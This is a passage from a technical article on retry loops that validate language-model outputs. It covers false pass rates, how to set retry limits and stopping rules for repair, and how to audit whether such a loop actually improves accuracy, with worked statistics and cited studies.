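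High limits also make sense in the difficulty-mix example once the check is good enough. If 1% of wrong answers pass, one attempt gives 50% right and 0.5% wrong, and unlimited attempts give about 96% right and 4% wrong. Every extra attempt adds at least 11 right answers for each wrong one, so a limit makes sense only if wrong answers are very harmful or the calls are expensive.

The hardest questions in the loop determine how low the false pass rate must be. If a model solves a question once in 100 attempts and the check accepts every right answer, a false pass rate of 1% makes a passing answer about as likely to be wrong as right. At a rate of one in 10,000, a passing answer is right 99% of the time. Proof checkers have even lower false pass rates when a person sets the statement to be proved in advance, so a loop that uses one can run for as long as its owner is willing to pay.

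Without a reliable check, coverage can be much higher than the accuracy of the returned answers. On the MATH problems, coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct reaches 98%, while Iyengar finds that the accuracy of a majority vote stays near 43%. A rare correct answer raises coverage but has almost no effect on a vote. Brown and colleagues also tried a model that scores answers, and neither this nor voting improved much after about 100 samples.

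Some studies count a question as solved before anyone has chosen an answer, which Emadi lists as one of three mismatches that recur across the literature. The other two are using information that a working product won't have, such as an answer key, and leaving out costs, such as building the verifier.

In the software results, the same tests selected the programs and scored them, so a wrong program that passed would have counted as a solution. Brown and colleagues also found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had flaky tests, which can give different verdicts on the same program. With such tests, each retry gives a faulty program another chance to pass by luck. Their results were similar without those problems, but a loop with a high retry limit needs checks that always give the same verdict on the same output.

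Tests can also reject correct answers. In another benchmark, the reference solutions for 35 of 122 programming problems failed those problems' own tests. Such errors mostly waste attempts, as long as some correct answers can pass.

### Sharing attempts among questions

A limit of five attempts is the same for every question, although some of those attempts would often be more useful on other questions. The fifth attempt is most useful on questions of middling difficulty. If a question has probability p of success on each attempt, the chance that the fifth attempt is the first to succeed is p(1 − p)^4, which is about 8% at p = 0.2, 1% at p = 0.01 and nearly zero at p = 0.9.

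*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) tested whether a system can solve more problems by giving up on hopeless ones. The baseline cycles through the unsolved problems, giving each one attempt per round. The alternative uses a related model's past results on the same problems to choose which one to attempt next. With a perfect check and an average of 16 attempts per problem, this raised the share of MATH problems solved by Pythia-1.4B, a small model, from 14% to 27%.

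The gain from deliberately giving up on questions the model can't solve depends on the checks passing very few wrong answers. On the hard workloads Bae tested, the gain fell by about 40% when 2% of wrong answers passed, and almost disappeared at 5%. At that 5% rate, the loop has a 56% chance of accepting a wrong answer within 16 attempts at a question the model can never solve. It then stops retrying, so giving up deliberately would save little. Rejecting 20% of correct answers barely reduced the gain.

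The models succeeded in only 1% to 9% of attempts on these extreme workloads. Bae's general condition is that the false pass rate must be well below the success rate.

The method also needs good information about which questions are hopeless. Without past results, no policy that Bae tried did noticeably better than taking turns. Difficulty ratings that strong language models gave from the problem text added at most 1.7 percentage points for the Pythia models. The method is therefore more useful for a test suite that runs every week, and so has past results, than for new documents.

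A loop that stops at the first passing answer can give its unused attempts to questions still without a passing answer. In Iyengar's simulation on programming problems, this raised the share solved by about 0.4 percentage points on average within the same total budget. Choosing each next question and model from updated estimates of their chances of success raised the gain to 0.56 points, though the difference between the two gains could be due to chance. Both gains were small because the models never solved most of the problems.

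### When to stop repairing

Feedback repair requires a different rule, since each repair starts from the previous answer and may spoil it. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, derive one from two rates. Let α be the chance that a repair corrects a wrong answer and β the chance that it breaks a right one. Another repair improves accuracy on average only while the chance that the current answer is right is below:

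α / (α + β)

This threshold varies widely between the two invented repair models from the earlier example. One corrects 20% of wrong answers and breaks 5% of right ones, so its threshold is 80%. The other corrects 10% and breaks 20%, so its threshold is 33%. Answers that fail only a format check are right in content 60% of the time, so the first model should repair them and the second should not. If no parser can read an answer as it stands, fixing it with code or drawing a new one is better.

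After the arithmetic check, only 30 of the 310 rejected answers (about 10%) were right. This is below both thresholds, so repairing them with either model would do more good than harm.

Wu and colleagues tested their rule with verifiers that make random mistakes and vote several times on each answer. In a deliberately hard setting based on grade-school maths, the rule beat a fixed schedule of five repairs by 60.6 percentage points, using 0.72 repairs on average. The gain was so large because the repairs were destructive. In some of their tests, a repair broke nearly 94% of right answers. An ordinary loop that stops as soon as an answer passes would avoid some of this damage.

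The pass rate is a poor signal for when to stop retrying. In their model, if the verifier's error rates drift, the share of answers it accepts can keep rising after true accuracy has started to fall.

### Setting the limit

Iyengar's planner is the most systematic published way to choose a limit. It starts from a pilot, usually with 32 samples per task, each with the verifier's verdict and a label for whether it is correct. It estimates how difficulty and the verifier's errors vary across tasks, predicts the success rate of each possible setup, and picks the best one within the budget. On new tasks, a version of the planner came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight on every benchmark. Each fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short on at least one benchmark.

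How strict a check should be can depend on how many attempts are allowed. When a coding agent had only one attempt, using a model to judge its patches lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the model rejected correct patches and the agent could not try again. The planner therefore used no check for one attempt, a lenient check for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

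The planner maximizes right answers and treats a wrong answer as no worse than a missing one. More attempts never hurt on that measure, so the budget is the only reason to stop. A team that cares about wrong answers has to subtract a penalty for them before comparing limits. The pilot must also resemble the real workload. All the forecasts Iyengar tested failed badly when small pilots came from older, weaker systems.

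A team without a planner can still apply the accuracy rule. It runs the loop on a sample of real questions with a generous limit, labels each passing answer as correct or incorrect, and groups the answers by the attempt on which they passed. The team then sets the limit at the last attempt before accuracy drops below c/(1 + c). In the difficulty-mix example, 1,000 questions would give 600 passes on the first attempt, 138 on the second and 76 on the third, so the accuracy estimates for later attempts would be less precise. If an estimate is close to the threshold, the lower limit is safer and uses fewer model calls.

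The attempt number is also useful after the team has set the limit. In the example, 83% of first-attempt passes are right, compared with 52% of second-attempt passes. The system can release the first group automatically and send the second to a reviewer.

When the attempts run out and nobody can produce a better answer at a reasonable price, the system should abstain. It has to mark the missing value differently from a zero or an empty field, so that the next program doesn't treat it as data.

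Switching to a stronger model is often better than allowing more retries. After two attempts in the example, 26 of 100 questions remain, nearly all of them hard. Unlimited retries with the same model would add about 10 right answers and 17 wrong ones. If a stronger model gets half of these questions right and 30% of its wrong answers pass, a single attempt with it would add 13 right answers and four wrong ones, and leave nine questions for a person.

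Some questions should go to a person before they reach the retry limit, for example when several independent attempts give the same answer and all fail the same rule. The person should see the rejected answers as well as the question, because the correct answer may be among them.

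## Measuring whether the loop made outputs more accurate

A retry loop returns only outputs that have passed its rules, so the pass rate can't show whether those outputs are accurate. To measure accuracy, the loop's owner needs people to judge a sample of outputs, including some that the validator rejected.

### Collecting the labels

The program should log every attempt, not just the one it returns. Each record should include the question, the attempt number, the prompt, the full output, the result of each rule check, and the versions of the model and the validator. The team can later run a changed rule on the stored outputs without calling the model again.

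The team draws a random sample of first attempts from this log, one per question, and has people label each as correct or wrong. It uses first attempts because no error message has influenced them and every question has one, whereas later attempts come mostly from hard questions.

Medical researchers make a similar comparison when they assess a new test against a more reliable one. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) warn in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* that a positive result may lead a doctor to search a scan more carefully for disease. A labeller who knows that the validator rejected an output may also look harder for a mistake, which makes the check seem better than it is. Labellers therefore shouldn't see the verdict. A missing brace in the raw output would reveal it, so it is better to show them only the extracted values beside the source.

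The labels must also be independent of the rules. If a labeller marks an output wrong because its passage has 74 words, the length rule will seem to detect an error only because the labeller applied the same rule. Pavlou and colleagues call this incorporation bias.

The sample should come from real use. Testing a check on good outputs and deliberately broken ones is easier, but planted errors may be more obvious than the ones a model makes. Pavlou and colleagues cite a review of 184 medical studies. Those that recruited patients and healthy people separately overestimated a test's performance about threefold, compared with those that drew both from one population.

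Labellers won't be able to judge every output. Dropping the outputs they can't judge removes many of the hardest cases, so the team should report the number of unjudged outputs and calculate the results twice, counting those outputs first as correct and then as wrong.

### A worked audit

Suppose a team audits the loop from the company report example, with its four rules about syntax, fields, passage length and verbatim quotation. It labels the first attempts at 400 reports:

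| | Passed | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 216 | 24 | 240 |
| Wrong | 136 | 24 | 160 |
| Total | 352 | 48 | 400 |

Of the 400 outputs, 240 are correct, so the base accuracy is 60%. The checks passed 216 of the 240 correct outputs (T = 0.90) and 136 of the 160 incorrect ones (F = 0.85), so the pass ratio, T/F, is about 1.06. Of the 352 outputs that passed, 61.4% are correct, which is also the accuracy predicted under blind resampling.

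A gain of 1.4 percentage points could easily be chance. Simel, Samsa and Matchar (1991), in *Likelihood ratios with confidence*, give a method for putting an interval around such a ratio. The 95% interval is:

T/F × e^(±1.96 × √((1 − T)/a + (1 − F)/b))

Here a is the number of correct outputs that passed (216) and b is the number of wrong outputs that passed (136). The square root is about 0.040, and the interval runs from 0.98 to 1.14. At a base accuracy of 60%, the ends of this interval correspond to accuracies of 59.5% and 63.2%. The loop may therefore have no effect on accuracy or even reduce it slightly, but it is unlikely to improve it much.

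To distinguish this gain from no gain, the team would need a larger sample. On a logarithmic scale, the interval extends 0.0776 either side of the estimate, but the estimate is only 0.0572 above zero, which represents no gain. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so the sample would have to grow by a factor of (0.0776/0.0572)², to about 740 first attempts, before the interval around an estimate of 1.06 excluded 1. Even then, about half of such audits would miss the gain because their estimates would be too low by chance. An 80% chance of detecting the gain would require about 1,500 first attempts. The arithmetic check described earlier, with a pass ratio of 3.2, would need only a few dozen.

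*Likelihood Ratio Positive*, part of the documentation for a statistics package, derives the sample-size formula, but its version for groups of unequal size omits a square in the last lines. A developer who copied that version would plan for 42 attempts instead of 740.

These intervals are less reliable when the counts are small. According to *Compbdt*, a paper on software for comparing diagnostic tests, Martín-Andrés and Álvarez-Hernández compared 73 ways to calculate an interval for a ratio of two proportions and found that the best was a version of the score method that adds 0.5 to each count.

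Labelling only the outputs that passed would give their accuracy but not T or F. Labelling a smaller share of the rejected outputs than of the passing ones inflates both rates. If the team labelled all 352 passing outputs but only a quarter of the 48 rejected ones, it would calculate T as 0.97 and F as 0.96, and the check would look even closer to useless. Counting each labelled rejection four times corrects this.

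### When passing marks the easy questions

The audit measures the accuracy of first attempts that pass. This predicts the accuracy of the loop's outputs only if the check can distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

Suppose half the questions are easy, with 90% of answers right and 90% passing, and half are hard, with 10% right and 30% passing. On any one question, right and wrong answers pass equally often, so retrying every question until an answer passes leaves overall accuracy at 50%. An audit of first attempts would still find T = 0.84 and F = 0.36, a ratio of 2.3, and 70% accuracy among passing outputs, because answers to easy questions are both more often right and more likely to pass.

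A milder version of this problem occurs with real data. Iyengar predicted how much accuracy would rise on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, if model judges voted nine times on each answer instead of once. Using acceptance rates pooled over all questions, with 16 attempts per question, Iyengar predicted a gain of 7.3 percentage points, but the actual gain was 3.3. Applying the formula to each question in the pilot and averaging the results gave a prediction of 3.3. A team can check for this problem by labelling several attempts at each question in a smaller set and comparing passes and failures within each question.

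### Labelling what the loop returns

Feedback repair changes what the model writes, so its results need their own labels, but we can already bound its accuracy from the audit. On the first attempt, 54% of questions get a right answer that passes and 34% get a wrong answer that passes, and the loop never retries these. Only the other 12% can change, so if every question eventually passes, the final accuracy will be between 54% and 66%, whatever the error messages contain.

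To find where it falls in that range, the team should label outputs that passed only after a retry. A sample of 200 gives their accuracy to within about 7 percentage points, and an error of that size changes the estimate of the loop's overall accuracy by less than one point. A random sample of all returned outputs would consist mostly of first attempts, whose accuracy the team has already measured.

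If the repairs fix the form without changing the content, half of the repaired outputs will be correct, because 24 of the 48 rejected outputs were. Overall accuracy is then exactly 60%, so feedback repair cancels the small gain from selection.

### Running the same questions four ways

An experiment can separate the effects of selection, error messages and extra attempts. The team runs the same questions in four ways, called arms, and labels the outputs for content. The last column gives the results expected from the audit if all the questions are equally hard.

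| Arm | What the program returns | Right answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | The first output, whether or not it passes | 60 |
| Random pick | One of as many attempts as blind resampling used, chosen at random | 60 |
| Blind resampling | The first output that passes | 61.4 |
| Feedback repair | The first output that passes, with error messages between attempts | 60 if repairs change only the form |

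Blind resampling and the random pick use the same number of attempts, so the difference in accuracy between them is due to the check's selection. The difference between feedback repair and blind resampling comes from showing the model its rejected output and the error message. Comparing feedback repair with the first attempt measures the overall gain but doesn't explain it.

The random pick should be as accurate as the first attempt. If it isn't, something else differed between the runs, such as the temperature or the model version.

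The random pick used as a control has to come from fresh attempts rather than the blind loop's own. The loop stops as soon as an attempt passes, so picking from its attempts would carry some of the check's selection into the control. With a perfect check and a base accuracy of 60%, such a pick would be right about 77% of the time.

If each arm generated its own outputs, telling 61.4% from 60% would take about 20,000 questions per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Starting blind resampling and the first-attempt arm from the same first attempt takes far fewer labels. The two arms then return the same output for the 88% of questions that pass at once, so only the rest need labels. About 2,500 questions are enough. Some 300 of them fail the first time, and each of those needs two labels. Feedback repair can start from the same failures, which adds a third label for each.

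Questions with no passing output must stay in the denominator, because otherwise an arm can look more accurate just by dropping the hard questions. In the earlier example with a mix of easy and hard questions, a loop limited to two attempts leaves 26% of questions unanswered, and 78% of its answers are right, compared with a base accuracy of 50%. But on the questions it did answer, a fresh, unchecked attempt would be right about 64% of the time, so about half of the apparent 28-point gain comes from dropping questions. Results for each arm should include the right, wrong and unanswered questions out of all those asked.

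### Why the loop's own validator cannot score it

If the validator scored the returned outputs, they would all get full marks. A second program doesn't help much if it relies on the same definitions as the validator.

Rovai (2026), in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, describes how this happened in a comparison of two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit. Two programs written in different languages produced the same seven counts, but three were wrong. One was the number of objects that one catalogue listed as still in orbit and the other did not. The programs gave 932, and the corrected figure was 220. Both used the same incorrect interpretation of one catalogue's status codes. For example, that catalogue ends its record for the Gemini 8 spacecraft when it docked with another vehicle. The programs therefore treated Gemini 8 as still in orbit and counted a conflict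 with the other catalogue, which records its landing.

Rovai then had three models write independent programs to check this count. Of 75 programs, 72 repeated the error, as did 29 of the 30 written with the catalogue's definitions in the prompt. This result covers one pipeline and one kind of mistake, but a team that has a model write both the validator and the scoring program runs the same risk.

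### Held-out checks

A held-out check is a test that the loop never uses to select outputs or write error messages. Stroebl and colleagues used held-out checks when they scored programs on extra tests beyond those used to select them. A held-out check costs less than human labels, but it only helps if it catches errors that the loop's own checks miss.

In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) counts a held-out check only if some known wrong answer passes every visible test but fails that check. In the study, a model wrote 96 solutions to each of four small programming tasks in batches of eight, with the two best from each batch used to start the next. Half of each score came from visible tests and half from a model acting as judge.

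One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. The winning program also merged intervals with a gap between them, turning 1–2 and 3–4 into 1–4. The visible test used 1–2 and 2–3, which a correct program also merges, so it did not expose the error. The judge's comments praised the faulty line. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 solutions scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed the held-out tests.

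Gozel also checked the held-out tests by running them on 16 deliberately broken programs, and they caught 15. They missed a program that reordered its input list, because the test meant to catch this used a list that was already in order. Of the 13 held-out tests, 12 met the criterion. Gozel discovered only after the experiments that two of the 13 required something the task description didn't ask for. The study had stored every solution, so Gozel could rerun the tests and confirm that neither affected the number of high-scoring failures. Two of the four tasks showed no problem, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, so the study is more useful for its method than for estimating typical rates.

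An audit supplies the known wrong answers that this criterion needs. In the worked example, 136 wrong outputs passed every rule. Suppose a new rule rejects any output that contradicts the accounts already on file, and it rejects 68 of these 136 but only four of the 216 correct outputs that passed. The new rule catches errors that the other rules miss. Adding it to the loop would raise the accuracy of passing outputs from 61% to 76%, but the team could no longer use it to score the loop. The team should also confirm the gain on new outputs, because it used these ones to choose the rule.

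Model judges can label more outputs than people can, but they need testing too. Gozel had the judge solve each task before seeing any solutions, then accept only those that matched its answer. This removed every high-scoring failure on the interval task. On another task, the judge's own answer was wrong, and high-scoring failures rose from 37 to 50 and from 41 to 75. The larger judge solved the interval task in one of three tries, while a smaller, cheaper one solved it every time and rarely accepted wrong solutions. Before relying on a model's labels, a team can test whether the model correctly answers the team's own questions.

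### Over-optimizing a proxy

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured a related problem, in which a system optimizes an imperfect score, or proxy, in place of what people want. The study used reward models, which predict the answers people will prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, a large reward model supplied the true score instead. Smaller models trained on its preferences served as the proxies.

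In best-of-n sampling, a program draws n answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score. As n grew, the true score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted this with a simple formula:

true score = d(α − βd)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how much the selected answers differ from what the model would otherwise write. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues attribute the fall after the peak mainly to unusual answers, for which the proxy is less reliable. For instance, a proxy trained on examples in which longer answers are usually better may give high scores to answers that are far too long.

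Blind resampling against a fixed rule is different because a passing output can't score any higher. If a share s of attempts pass, the KL divergence is ln(1/s), no matter how many attempts the developer allows. The audited check has s = 0.88, so its divergence is 0.13, compared with 0.19 for choosing the better of two answers. Extra attempts on a single question therefore can't turn a helpful rule into a harmful one.

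The curve matters more when the developer makes the rules stricter. With a scored verifier, for example, the developer can keep raising the passing score. Dorner and colleagues show that raising it approaches the same accuracy as best-of-n as the number of attempts grows. Feedback repair, training on the check, and rewriting the prompt until more outputs pass can also produce outputs unlike the ones the team used to measure T and F.

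More labels allow more optimization, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of labelled comparisons. A team would have to roughly square the number of comparisons to make use of twice the divergence. This result concerns learned scores, not fixed rules, but it is a reason to be careful about tuning a loop repeatedly on one small audit.

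### Signs of trouble

The clearest warning is a pass rate that rises while labelled accuracy stays flat. In Gozel's interval task, the average score reached about 0.97 while the solutions passed only two-thirds of the held-out tests. A team can notice this only if it keeps labelling outputs, so labelling a small random sample every month is more useful than one large audit at launch.

Returned outputs may also be shorter or vaguer than the rejected ones. Length alone is not enough to judge accuracy, because Bae found that correct answers were shorter than wrong ones in every workload tested. Comparing the rejected and returned outputs for the same question is better because it shows what was lost. Losing the year or a qualification may be harmful, unlike losing a repeated sentence.

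If 5% of first attempts return "unknown" but almost no final outputs do, the loop has probably replaced honest answers with guesses, and someone should check a sample of the replacements against the sources.

Late attempts may be wrong more often than early ones. This can happen just because the remaining questions are hard, so the team should compare repaired outputs with outputs resampled without the error messages for the same questions. If the repaired outputs are less accurate, the error messages are reducing accuracy.

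### What to report

Readers need the counts as well as the percentages to recalculate the intervals. The right-hand column uses figures from the worked audit where available.

| Figure to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Sample and how the team drew it | First attempts at 400 reports, chosen at random |
| Labelling | Who labelled, whether they saw the verdicts, how often two labellers agreed, and how many outputs they couldn't judge |
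| Base accuracy | 240 of 400 (60%) |
| True and false pass rates | 216 of 240 (0.90) and 136 of 160 (0.85) |
| Pass ratio with its interval | 1.06 (0.98 to 1.14) |
| Predicted accuracy under blind resampling | 61.4%, if the questions are equally hard |
| First attempts with the check but no retries | 54% right, 34% wrong, 12% unanswered |
| Final outputs in each arm | Right, wrong and unanswered, out of all questions asked |
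| Accuracy by attempt number | Separate figures for outputs that passed on the first, second and later attempts |
| Cost | 1.14 attempts per question on average under blind resampling |
| Setup | Versions of the model, prompt and rules, and the retry limit |
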